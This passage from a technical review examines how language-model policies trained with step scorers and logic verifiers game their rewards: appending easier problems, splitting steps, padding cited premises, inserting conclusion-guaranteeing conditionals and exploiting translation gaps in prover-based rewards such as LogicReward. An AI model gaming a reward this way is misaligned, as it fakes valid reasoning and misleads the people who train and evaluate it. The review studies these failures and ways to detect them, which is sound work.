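In the AIME runs, as in the hard problem in the four-answer example, the policy had almost no correct solutions to learn from. The smaller Skywork scorer was also poor at finding errors. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 36.4 on ProcessBench for a Skywork scorer of that size, compared with 67.5 for the paper's own best scorer. The AIME runs therefore show that training can fail this badly, but not how often it does.

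A more capable policy given easier problems can improve before it fails. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter policy trained only on step scores improved from 39.5% to 49.3% on five mathematics tests, then began to write empty or irrelevant replies.

*ScalePRM* reports the most encouraging result. Rahman and colleagues trained scorers without human labels or correct answers. A language model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. These synthetic labels are not exact, and matched the researchers' own judgments on 89% of 788 steps. The scorer that worked best as a reward writes a short explanation and a verdict for every step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Only the final verdict served as the reward.

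In the first attempts to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and test accuracy fell almost to zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then append another that it could solve. In one example, the question was how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, a walking speed, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The multiplication was correct, and the solution earned the full reward.

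Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only outputs that contained exactly one answer and nothing after it. The policy then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. A policy trained on the correct final answers scored 43.9%. A learned scorer can therefore be a very good reward, at least when simple rules block the most obvious exploit. The tests measured only final answers, so we cannot tell whether the reasoning steps also became more valid.

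### When the number of steps affects the reward

The same project tried to make more use of the step verdicts. One formula was

reward = 0.6 × (final verdict) + 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct),

where the final verdict is 1 or 0. The policy responded by splitting its solutions into more steps. In one example, it had to find every number base above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and add those bases together. Early in training it took 19 steps, and later it took 39. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, but the later one used separate steps to announce that it was considering a number and to write that number out.

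Splitting a solution into more steps raises its reward because a single step marked wrong then makes up a smaller share of the total. If the scorer marks one step wrong, the share marked correct is 18/19 in a solution with 19 steps and 38/39 in one with 39. The longer version's reward is about 0.011 higher. This difference is tiny, but if every solution in a group gets the same final verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of steps marked correct, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

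This formula, which encouraged the policy to split its steps, gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tested with the scorer, even though splitting a valid step does not make it invalid. With another formula that also encouraged splitting, they found that the scorer had trouble judging very long solutions and marked few steps as wrong. Splitting steps can therefore also make a policy's errors harder to catch.

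A third formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. The policy put its whole solution into one step, which avoided the division.

### Good for selection, bad for training

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used step scores much more cautiously in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They normally trained policies on whether the final answer was correct, and used step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem was wrong, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the solutions in a group get the same reward.

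Even this limited use of step scores could do harm. The policy averaged 59.2% on six mathematics tests before training and 63.0% after training on final answers alone. The table shows the results of training with step scores from different scorers.

| Reward | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 63.0% |
| With a scorer trained on human step labels | 59.0% |
| With Qwen's scorer | 63.3% |
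| With Gan and colleagues' scorer | 65.4% |

Using the scorer trained on human labels as a reward cancelled the entire benefit of training. The same type of scorer did well at selection, where best-of-n raised accuracy from 64.4% to 69.1%, averaged over six language models and several values of n. The researchers trained this scorer on only a fifth of a standard set of human labels, so the result is weak evidence about human labels in general. But it does show that a scorer can improve best-of-n and still be a poor reward. This is a reason for caution about FoVer, whose scorers have only been used for selection.

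Gan and colleagues' own scorer estimates both the chance that a step introduces an error and the chance that it repairs an earlier one. It learns from final answers as well as step labels. Training with this scorer gained 2.4 points over training on final answers alone, so whether step scores help or hurt can depend on the quality of the scorer.

### Why coherent text scores well

An appended matrix problem should not fool a scorer that compares the solution with the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much scorers depend on the question by removing it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the small Skywork scorer chose one. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

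| What the scorer saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, one solution per problem | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% |
| Solution with an unrelated question | 65.4% |
| Question and only the first half of the steps | 64.6% |

The scorer kept about four-fifths of its benefit without the question in its input, but lost nearly all of it without the second half of the solution. Differences of a point or less mean little in this experiment, but a second experiment had room for larger differences. With a smaller Llama policy and another scorer, best-of-8 raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. Accuracy reached 32.2% when the scorer was not given the question and 24.0% when it was given unrelated questions, which is worse than no selection.

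Xu and colleagues conclude that the scorers mainly judge whether a solution is coherent. But the scorers may instead be checking the work, since solutions usually repeat the problem's numbers and goal, and a good scorer could infer most of the question from them. The results for unrelated questions fit both explanations, because a mismatched question makes the whole text incoherent and also gives a scorer that checks the work the wrong information.

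Coherence is a useful signal when the solutions come from an ordinary policy, because muddled solutions are often wrong. It becomes much less useful when the policy trains on it, because the policy can learn to write text in which every line fits the previous one, even if the first line isn't true of the problem. This would explain the elaborate wrong solutions in the Skywork run, and perhaps the appended problems in *ScalePRM*, although that project used a different type of scorer.

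The question given to a validity scorer includes the premises. If the scorer gives much the same rating without them, it may be inferring them from the solution, and a policy could then earn a high score by inventing its own premises. Synthetic data has an advantage here because a scorer trained on FLD's examples with deleted premises has to detect missing support.

### Which failures would a synthetic logic scorer invite?

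The failures fall into four types, which differ in what the reward pays for.

| Failure | What the policy does | What makes it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate form | Writes elaborate reasoning that is wrong | The scorer responds to style or coherence |
| Empty safety | Avoids any claim that could be wrong | The reward punishes errors but does not require progress |
| Step splitting | Divides easy steps into smaller ones | The reward rises with the number or share of correct steps |
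| Substituted content | Solves a different, easier problem | The scorer does not tie the solution to the question |

Substituted content is probably the easiest to prevent in the closed setting. A logic problem states the conclusion to be proved, so a program can check that the argument ends with it. In the open setting, the policy could argue for a weaker claim than the one the user asked about.

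The risk that a model will learn to avoid penalties by saying little depends on the scorer's design. A scorer that rates whether a stated conclusion follows from the text should reject an empty argument, because nothing in it supports the conclusion. A scorer that rates steps separately and reports the lowest score, as FoVer's does, is vulnerable to this problem. MuseD may have produced a mild version of it with preference pairs that also penalized bad steps, since the policy trained on them completed less of each proof.

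Models are likely to split their reasoning into smaller steps whenever the reward averages or adds up step scores. Training the scorer on synthetic proofs may encourage this even when the reward isn't calculated that way, because generators like FLD apply one basic rule at a time, so an argument in very small steps looks like the training data. This may be part of why MuseD's logic-only run produced so many repeated steps, although its scorer rated whole answers.

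A scorer trained on synthetic logic seems most likely to fail by rewarding elaborate, formal-looking arguments even when they are invalid. This failure is still common among scorers of mathematics. *H²R* (2026) reports that 34.2% of wrong solutions received high scores for their reasoning. That project gives no reward when the final answer is wrong, but an open argument has no final answer to check. Scorers trained on templates can also have trouble with ordinary prose, in which the RuleTaker classifier failed to recognise most four-step conclusions. Matched pairs of valid and invalid examples do not fix this, because both examples in a pair have the same template form. The scorer learns to prefer a valid template argument to an invalid one, but it never has to rank a valid argument in plain prose above an invalid one with numbered premises.

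## Can a model raise its score by listing more premises?

A policy can raise its validity score by listing more premises, even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid (monotonicity), so a policy in the open setting can keep adding them until its argument becomes valid. A learned scorer may give the policy another incentive to add premises, because problems with more rules are more often labelled "true" in typical synthetic data.

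### Two premises that always work

Suppose a policy writes, "Rents rose 8% last year, so the city should cap rents." The conclusion does not follow. The policy can fix this by adding, "If rents rose 8% last year, then the city should cap rents." The argument is now valid, and the policy needed no knowledge of housing to repair it. For premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C, the general form of the extra premise is

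(P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) → C.

Logicians call the conditional "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" an argument's associated or corresponding conditional. Adding it as a premise makes the argument valid even if the original premises have nothing to do with the conclusion. *Implicit premises*, a textbook chapter by Stephanie Gibbons and Justine Kingsbury (CAUL, 2024), gives the argument that fish can't ride bicycles, so the moon isn't made of green cheese. Adding "if fish can't ride bicycles, then the moon is not made of green cheese" makes it valid.

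The policy can also list the conclusion as a premise. Saylor Academy's *Begging the Question* gives the example "capital punishment is morally permissible; therefore, capital punishment is morally permissible". This argument is valid because the same sentence can't be both true and false in any situation. A policy would probably reword the premise, for example as "the state may rightly execute some criminals", so a search for repeated sentences would miss it.

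A pure validity score does not penalize either move. eCampusOntario's *The Problem of Missing Premises* discusses deductivism, the view that all good arguments are valid, and the related practice of adding premises to an argument until it becomes valid. Once someone does this to every argument, they are all equally good as inferences and differ only in how true or plausible their premises are. If a policy learns to include the conditional in every answer, an exact scorer will correctly give every answer full marks. The scores then don't show which argument is better, and a more accurate validity scorer would not help. With a learned scorer, the answers' scores may differ only because of small differences in format, which GRPO would magnify.

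Even in the closed setting, where a checker can reject invented premises, the policy can cite stated facts that are irrelevant to the conclusion. A score based only on validity does not penalize these extra premises.

### Testing a policy that can cite too much

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests this closed version of the problem. Its tasks come from access control, where a list of rules determines whether an AI agent may use a tool, for example to send an email. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the authentication level and whether the message contains personal data. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each. The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

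A set of features is sufficient if every request that shares those features gets the same decision. Sufficiency is validity with the access rules as background premises, because the cited features guarantee the decision. Sufficiency is monotonic, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when the policy cites more features. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

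The exact reward is the F1 score of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites.

In one explanation from late in training, the policy cited eight features, of which three mattered. The explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its F1 score was about 0.55. A verifier that checked only sufficiency scored the same explanation 1.00.

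The researchers built seven flawed verifiers and used each to train the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B for 150 steps. They also scored every answer with the exact reward, but did not use those scores in training. After initial fine-tuning on examples, the model's true reward was 0.731 on 96 test requests from four sets of rules not seen in training. The table shows one run for each verifier. The selection error and average gap come from an audit of the verifiers, described below.

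| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Average gap | True reward after training | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Sufficiency | Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Recall only | Has no precision term | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
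| Random noise | Misrecords each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875 | 5.0 to 3.3 |
| Coarse features | Treats related features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844 | 6.2 to 4.2 |
| LLM judge | Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

With the exact reward, a second run reached 0.905, for an average of 0.871. With the sufficiency verifier, the reported score on the test requests rose to 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. In a second run, it ended at 0.639. The policy went from citing about five of the ten features per explanation to citing between eight and nine. The recall-only verifier failed in the same way, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

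The sufficiency verifier computed its scores exactly, so errors in a learned scorer cannot explain this result. Citing only the right features would also have earned a full score, but the policy would have had to identify them. Citing nearly every feature earns the same score without that step, which is probably why training favoured it.

In the first sufficiency run, the average explanation shrank from 65 words to 57 while the number of cited features rose, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the padding.

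The policy in this experiment padded its answers with facts about the request, but it had nothing to gain from inventing new rules. A policy in the open setting has the same incentive to cite too many premises, and it can also invent any premise it needs.

### Auditing a verifier before training

The researchers also tested whether they could identify the harmful verifiers in advance. For 60 requests, they generated short texts whose cited features they knew. Some cited the right features, some cited all ten, and others cited only irrelevant ones or just stated the decision. They scored these texts with each verifier and with the exact reward, without needing a policy model.

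The audit gives each verifier's selection error (how often it scores the worse of two texts higher) and its average gap, which is the verifier's score minus the exact reward. A positive gap means the verifier's scores are too high on average.

Selection error separated the harmless verifiers from the harmful ones fairly well. In the table, the three flawed verifiers with selection errors below 0.1 produced policies about as good as those trained on the exact reward. The four with selection errors of about 0.2 or more produced policies that ended below the starting point, although the drop for the outcome-only verifier was within the margin of error. That verifier provided no training signal on 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every answer stated the right decision and the answers in a group usually got the same score.

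To predict the size of the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, the researchers fitted the formula

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differ within a group. A short pilot run can estimate u. They found β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted loss of 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20.

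The difference between the two values of β suggests that optimism is more than twice as harmful, but this depends on the adjustment for u. The recall-only and noisy verifiers had almost the same selection error, and their policies lost similar amounts, 0.179 and 0.193. The recall-only verifier looks worse only because half of its training steps had no effect. The two verifiers clearly failed in different ways. The policy trained with the recall-only verifier learned to pad and received a near-perfect score from it, while the noisy verifier scored its policy too low. A developer would notice the noisy verifier's problem much sooner.

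The researchers repeated the experiment with a second implementation of the training code, in which the recall-only policy lost 0.122 and the noisy one lost 0.018. This difference is better evidence that optimistic verifiers do more harm. The sufficiency verifier again caused a loss in all ten comparisons, and in seven of them the loss exceeded two standard errors. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. In the first comparison, the loss was 0.084, while the formula had predicted 0.311.

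The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for the difference. The policy's initial ability did matter for another model, Phi-3.5-mini, whose loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 with more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use the audit to find verifiers that reward padding, but not to estimate how much damage those verifiers will do.

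The result for the LLM judge is encouraging but narrow. Early in training, the judge scored answers 0.884 on average when their true reward was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit predicted little harm, and the policy ended at 0.865, level with the exact-reward runs. However, the judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program computed precision and recall from that list. The judge did not assess whether the reasons justified the decision. The result also comes from a single run.

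Padding also carried over to new tasks. The researchers tested six models on access rules adapted from public software projects. The model trained on sufficiency still cited almost everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 score of 0.779 was the highest of the six, compared with 0.728 for the untrained model, though the differences were within the margin of error. Some of these rule sets involve only three or five features, which leaves few irrelevant ones to cite. A reward that includes precision may therefore still give padded answers a high score when most of the available premises are relevant.

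### Why a policy should still state its premises

Penalizing every premise would discourage padding, but it would also encourage the policy to leave out premises the argument needs. CAUL's chapter discusses the argument "Co-sleeping is risky for the baby. So no one should do it." Adding the premise that no one should do anything with a baby that carries a risk would make the argument valid. Written out, this premise is obviously false, because it would rule out taking a baby in a car, but readers of the original two sentences could easily miss how much the argument depends on it.

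A language model used as a judge can miss it too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, had models write proofs for logic puzzles that each have between 2 and 19 different solutions. In one step, a model combined the statements "Operational" and "Dispensers" to conclude "Controlled". The puzzle contained a rule that permits this,

Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled,

but the model did not cite it. The theorem prover Prover9 rejected the step because the conclusion does not follow from the two cited statements. The LLM judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias, in which the judge supplies the missing premise from the context or from its own knowledge. Another model's proof cited the rule, and both the prover and the judges accepted it. With judges like these, a policy gains nothing by stating the premise that makes its argument valid.

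The judges could also be too strict. One judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rejected a valid step of the form "A or B; if A, then not infected; if B, then not infected; therefore not infected". Wu and colleagues think that judges make mistakes when a step compresses several inferences into one. Training against such a judge could lead a policy to split steps that were already valid.

Three LLM judges agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps overall, even though they could consult reference solutions. When a language model translated the steps into formulas and Prover9 checked them, agreement with the annotators was about 98% to 99%. The annotators were co-authors of the paper. The judges were models from 2025, so current judges may well do better.

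The missing rule in this example is the associated conditional of the step. It is legitimate here because the puzzle states it, whereas a sentence of exactly the same form was a trick in the argument about rents because the policy made it up. A validity scorer that is given only the argument cannot distinguish the two cases.

A policy also shouldn't have to state every assumption behind an argument. eCampusOntario's chapter describes Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Achilles infers Z from A, B and "if A and B, then Z". The tortoise asks him to add a further premise, that if all of those are true, then Z is true. Once Achilles adds it, the tortoise can ask for another premise covering the longer argument, and so on forever. A scorer that marked arguments down for every unstated assumption could similarly reward an ever-growing list. Theorem provers avoid this regress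 by using fixed rules of inference, which don't have to be stated as premises.

### What a score must add to validity

Philosophers who study everyday arguments have long judged them by more than validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* notes that a good argument needs true or acceptable premises as well as a conclusion that follows from them. Under the well-known criteria in Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, the premises must be relevant, acceptable and sufficient for the conclusion. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair argues that these criteria are still useful, though in much-modified roles.

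A minimality check detects padding. Wu and colleagues define a minimal support for a conclusion as a set of premises that entails it and has no smaller subset that does. To check this, a solver removes each premise in turn and tests whether the conclusion still follows, which takes only one call per premise. Testing single removals is enough because entailment is monotonic, so if any smaller subset entailed the conclusion, the argument would still be valid with just one premise removed.

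A policy could evade the minimality test by joining an irrelevant claim to a necessary one with "and", since removing the combined premise would break the argument. The checker should split such premises first. Even then, "P; if P, then C; therefore C" and "C; therefore C" usually pass, because the test checks only whether the argument needs each premise.

**Plausibility** is a check on those. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a useful theorem. Let the uncertainty U of a statement be 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises:

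U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + … + U(Pₙ).

For an argument that consists of P and "if P, then C", rearranging this gives

U(if P, then C) ≥ U(C) − U(P).

Suppose the claim that the city should cap rents has a probability of 0.5, and the claim that rents rose has a probability of 0.95. The conditional "if rents rose, the city should cap rents" must then have an uncertainty of at least 0.45. Adding it as a premise moves nearly all the doubt about the conclusion into that premise, where a scorer with accurate plausibility estimates would detect it.

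The theorem also gives a reason to penalize unnecessary premises. In the encyclopedia's example, three premises with an uncertainty of 1/11 each allow the conclusion an uncertainty of up to 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises this limit to 4/11. A more refined version of the theorem weights each premise by how much the argument depends on it, so an irrelevant premise has a weight of zero. This version better measures how well the argument supports its conclusion, but it doesn't penalize irrelevant premises, so a score based on it would need a separate test of whether every premise is necessary.

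Relevance is necessary because an argument can be valid, minimal and sound without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. In the argument about fish and the moon, for example, the first premise is true, and the conditional is true in classical logic simply because the moon is not made of green cheese. A policy can use this trick to argue for any true conclusion, and checking whether each premise is true will not expose it.

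A reader can't assess the added conditional without already having a view about the conclusion. Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, describes it as little more than a question-begging assurance that the gap can be filled. The philosopher Michael Scriven, quoted in eCampusOntario's chapter, requires an added premise to be new, which rules out one that only restates the supposed link between the premises and the conclusion.

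A policy might satisfy this rule by generalizing the conditional, for example to "cities should cap rents whenever they rise by 8% in a year". That would be an improvement, because a reader could test the general claim against other cities. But according to the chapter, such generalizations can go well beyond what the original argument claimed. This matters less when the policy writes the general premise itself than when a critic attributes it to someone else.

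**Grounding** means checking where a premise comes from. In the closed setting, a program can compare each premise with those in the problem, and some prover-based rewards, such as LogicReward, include a separate score for premises. In the open setting, a premise might be grounded in a source that the policy cites or in widely accepted knowledge, but someone still has to judge whether the source supports it. Moral premises, such as a claim about how much risk to a baby is acceptable, may have no agreed source.

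Synthetic logic problems do little to help a scorer judge plausibility or grounding in the open setting. Generators such as MuseD's and FLD are designed to keep world knowledge out of their problems, so a scorer trained only on such data has no examples that show one premise to be more believable than another.

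## Does a theorem prover in place of the scorer solve the problem?

A theorem prover works on formulas, so wording such as numbered premises or a "therefore" cannot affect its result. FoVer used provers only to label a scorer's training data, but several newer projects use the prover's results in the reward. This removes the learned model that scores validity, but usually leaves in place another learned model that translates prose into formulas.

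### From prose to a reward

The policy writes its argument as separate steps. The policy or a separate language model then translates each step's premises and conclusion into formulas. A solver checks each step, as one did for FoVer's labels, and a fixed rule converts the verdicts into a reward.

The solver's verdict is exact, but only for the formulas it receives. Consider the argument "Only managers have access; Dana is a manager; therefore Dana has access." It is invalid because some managers may lack access. If the translator renders the first premise as "every manager has access", the solver will correctly pass the translated argument, and the policy will earn a reward for an invalid one.

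If the policy writes both the prose and the formulas, the two can also come to express different arguments. The solver then checks the argument in the formulas, but the reader sees only the one in the prose, which nobody has checked.

### PRoSFI's structured steps

PRoSFI, the method in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, avoids most of the translation. Its problems come from ProverQA, a synthetic dataset that has every premise in both English and formal notation, and the prompt includes both versions. The policy reasons in prose and then summarizes its reasoning in JSON. Each step in the summary has four fields:

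- an identifier, which later steps can cite
- its dependencies, meaning the premises and earlier steps it relies on (at most four)
- its conclusion, written as one new formula
- the name of the inference rule it uses

The premises of one problem are that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, that Hattie has moral courage, and that Hattie gains community respect if she stands up for her principles. The trained policy's first step cites the first two premises and concludes that Hattie stands up for her principles. Its second step combines this with the third premise to reject the claim that she does not gain respect. The prover checks each step using only the formulas the step cites.

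The reward has four levels:

| Reward | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The answer is right and every step passes |
| 0.3 | The answer is right but at least one step fails |
| 0.1 | The format is usable but the answer is wrong |
| 0 | The format is unusable |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 problems. They compared PRoSFI with training on final answers alone, and with a version in which the policy had to write complete proofs in the language of the theorem prover Lean. The table shows results on ProverQA's hard problems and on 128 harder ones the researchers generated. "Valid throughout" means the answer was right and a language model judged all the reasoning valid.

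| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: valid throughout | Harder: right answer | Harder: valid throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard problems right and reasoned validly throughout on 9.0%. Training on final answers alone doubled the share it got right, but about 70% of the resulting solutions reached the right answer through reasoning that the judge rejected. In one, the model inferred that a character was "selfless" from the fact that she was "not self-centered". A prover would reject this step because the two descriptions are separate symbols and no premise connects them.

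PRoSFI also helped on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in training, the share of solutions judged valid throughout was 80.9% with PRoSFI, compared with 47.9% with outcome-only training.

Writing complete Lean proofs worked badly. Only 13.8% of answers to the hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that compiled were typically a single command such as "simp", which tells Lean to simplify the statement automatically. Such a proof confirms that the conclusion follows but has little connection to the policy's reasoning.

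### What can pass every check

The PRoSFI paper acknowledges that a solution can pass every check and still contain invalid reasoning, because the formulas may not cover everything in the prose. The prover reads only the JSON summary, so a policy could reason badly in prose, write a correct summary, and get the full reward.

The prover can also fill in reasoning that the policy skips. Hattie's gain in respect follows from three premises. A single step that cited all three and stated the answer would pass, because the solver would derive the missing intermediate conclusion itself, much as "simp" does in Lean. PRoSFI's limit of four dependencies prevents this only when the answer needs more than four premises.

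The reward does not check the rule's name, and citing an irrelevant premise cannot make a step fail because entailment is monotonic. When the researchers read ten PRoSFI outputs themselves, they found one that cited unnecessary premises and another that named the wrong rule. Five of the other eight contained invalid deductions.

That reading was also the only test of GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that produced the "valid throughout" figures. The researchers agreed with its verdicts on all ten outputs they read from the outcome-only policy, and found it slightly too strict on PRoSFI's. Ten agreements out of ten are still compatible with an error rate of about one in four. Errors at that rate could not easily produce a difference of 54 percentage points unless the judge is biased towards the style that PRoSFI teaches. It may be, since the trained policy's prose also cites numbered premises and names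 inference rules, but the small check found a bias in the opposite direction.

### Checking the rule as well as the result

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) closes some of these loopholes with a method called PROOF-R1. A solver first tests whether a step's conclusion follows from its dependencies. A second program checks that the named rule leads from those dependencies to that conclusion, and a third check rejects steps that make no real progress. Later steps cannot rely on a conclusion that failed.

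PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the dependencies and gives credit for a correct answer only to the steps it depends on. Adding valid but irrelevant deductions therefore earns the policy none of this credit, though any step can still earn credit for passing its own checks.

The table shows what the step checks contributed on hard ProverQA problems. The policies in the "without" rows trained only on the credit for right answers.

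| Model | Step checks in training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that follow by the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Without | 37.9% | 40.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without | 90.3% | 82.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | With | 92.6% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

For Qwen3-8B, the checks hardly changed the number of right answers, but they raised the share of steps that correctly applied the stated rule by more than 30 points. Without the checks, the policy often reached a valid conclusion but gave the wrong justification for it. The smaller improvement in Qwen2.5 suggests that exact feedback has a limited effect if the policy rarely writes a correct step.

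The improvement carried over to FOLIO, whose problems sometimes need inference rules that ProverQA lacks. PROOF-R1 raised the share of logically valid steps there from 64.5% to 82.6%.

These experiments raise some doubt about PRoSFI's high accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several other methods, including PRoSFI, and none of the resulting models answered more than 40.0% of the hard problems correctly, compared with 93.0% in PRoSFI's own experiments. Differences in the test problems may explain part of the gap, as may the PRoSFI researchers' removal of every problem whose answer was "uncertain".

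Removing those problems also removes an important test of reasoning, which is whether the model recognizes that nothing follows. *Logic-Verified GRPO* (2026) includes them and trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward that rises with the validity of individual steps, as checked by Z3. The model recognized 41.7% of "unknown" conclusions before training and 55.6% afterwards, while training on final answers alone lowered the figure to 38.9%. These percentages match 15, 20 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the test may have been very small. An improvement is still plausible, because a model that learns to check its derivations should notice more often when it has none.

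### LogicReward's formulas

PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 need premises that someone has already formalized. *LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary text, so a language model has to translate every step for Isabelle. *LogicReward* scores each step on its premises and its logic.

For the premises, they compare each sentence q₁, …, qₘ that the step uses as a premise with the problem's given premises p₁, p₂ and so on:

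premise validity = (1/m) Σⱼ maxₖ cos(qⱼ, pₖ).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two sentences and equals 1 when they are identical. The logic score has three cases:

- 1 if the translation is grammatical and Isabelle confirms the inference
- 0 if the translation is grammatical and Isabelle does not confirm it
- the model's average probability for the words of the inference if the translation is ungrammatical

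A step's score is the average of its premise validity and its logic score, and the reasoning score is the average over all steps. The final LogicScore gives equal weight to the reasoning score and to whether the answer is right.

Cosine similarity rewards a policy for restating the problem. Suppose solution A has only valid steps but paraphrases the given premises, so its premise validity is 0.8. Each step scores (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90, and if the answer is right, the LogicScore is (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.95.

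Solution B makes one real inference, which is invalid and scores (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.40. It then adds nine steps that each copy a given premise and restate it as the conclusion. These steps are valid and score 1.00 each, so the reasoning score is (0.40 + 9)/10 = 0.94. If B still gives the right answer, its LogicScore is 0.97, higher than A's. The prompt includes an instruction to draw a new conclusion at every step, but the formulas don't enforce it.

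The formula can also penalize ordinary multi-step reasoning, because it compares each step's premises only with the original premises. A step may use an earlier conclusion as a premise, and that conclusion may not closely resemble any of the original ones. The paper's pseudocode instead uses only the highest similarity in each step, so one copied sentence would keep any number of invented ones from being detected.

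### When the translation fails

In the third case, where the translation is ungrammatical, the logic score again depends on a learned judgment, the average probability that the model gives the words of the inference. If that average is 0.9, the step earns 0.9, whereas a step that Isabelle can read but not confirm earns 0. A policy trained directly on this reward would therefore score higher by producing text that the translator cannot handle, unless more than 90% of its readable steps passed. Familiar, fluent wording would also raise the score of such text, because language models give that wording high probabilities.

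The policy could also exploit what the researchers call soft unification. A prover treats "dad" and "father" as unrelated symbols, so the researchers have the policy add to each step an assumption that supplies such obvious links. This makes more translations grammatical and more steps provable. But no formula scores the assumption, so the policy could use it to add an argument's associated conditional, and the step would pass Isabelle without lowering premise validity.

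The researchers also revise some failed steps using Isabelle's error messages. A language model rewrites the assumption and Isabelle tests the step again, until it passes or the attempts run out. This raised the average reward from 0.47 to 0.60. Some of the revisions surely supplied harmless missing facts, but the same search would also find an assumption that already contains the conclusion.

No one has yet tested whether a policy would learn to exploit these weaknesses during online training. Xu and colleagues collected eight answers to each of about 6,000 questions, used the highest-scoring answers for supervised training, and then trained with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They note that checking every step would slow online reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show how well LogicReward selects training data, but provide little evidence of how reliable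 it would be under stronger optimization pressure.

### What LogicReward achieved

Training on the selected data improved Llama 3.1 8B on all eight test sets and Qwen3-8B on six. Qwen3-8B lost 0.4 points on PrOntoQA, where it had scored 100%, and 4.7 points on LogiQA, which consists of reading-comprehension questions from Chinese civil-service exams.

A comparison with other ways of scoring the same pool of answers is more informative. All the models in the table are Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way on answers selected by different scores.

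| Test set | LogicReward | Learned reward model | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-LogiEval | 79.0% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| ProofWriter | 48.4% | 59.1% | 52.4% |
| FOLIO | 57.1% | 52.4% | 36.7% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.3% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| ProverQA | 60.1% | 62.1% | 52.3% |
| LogiQA | 56.0% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| e-SNLI | 62.1% | 56.4% | 66.7% |
| QASC | 97.8% | 97.0% | 89.8% |

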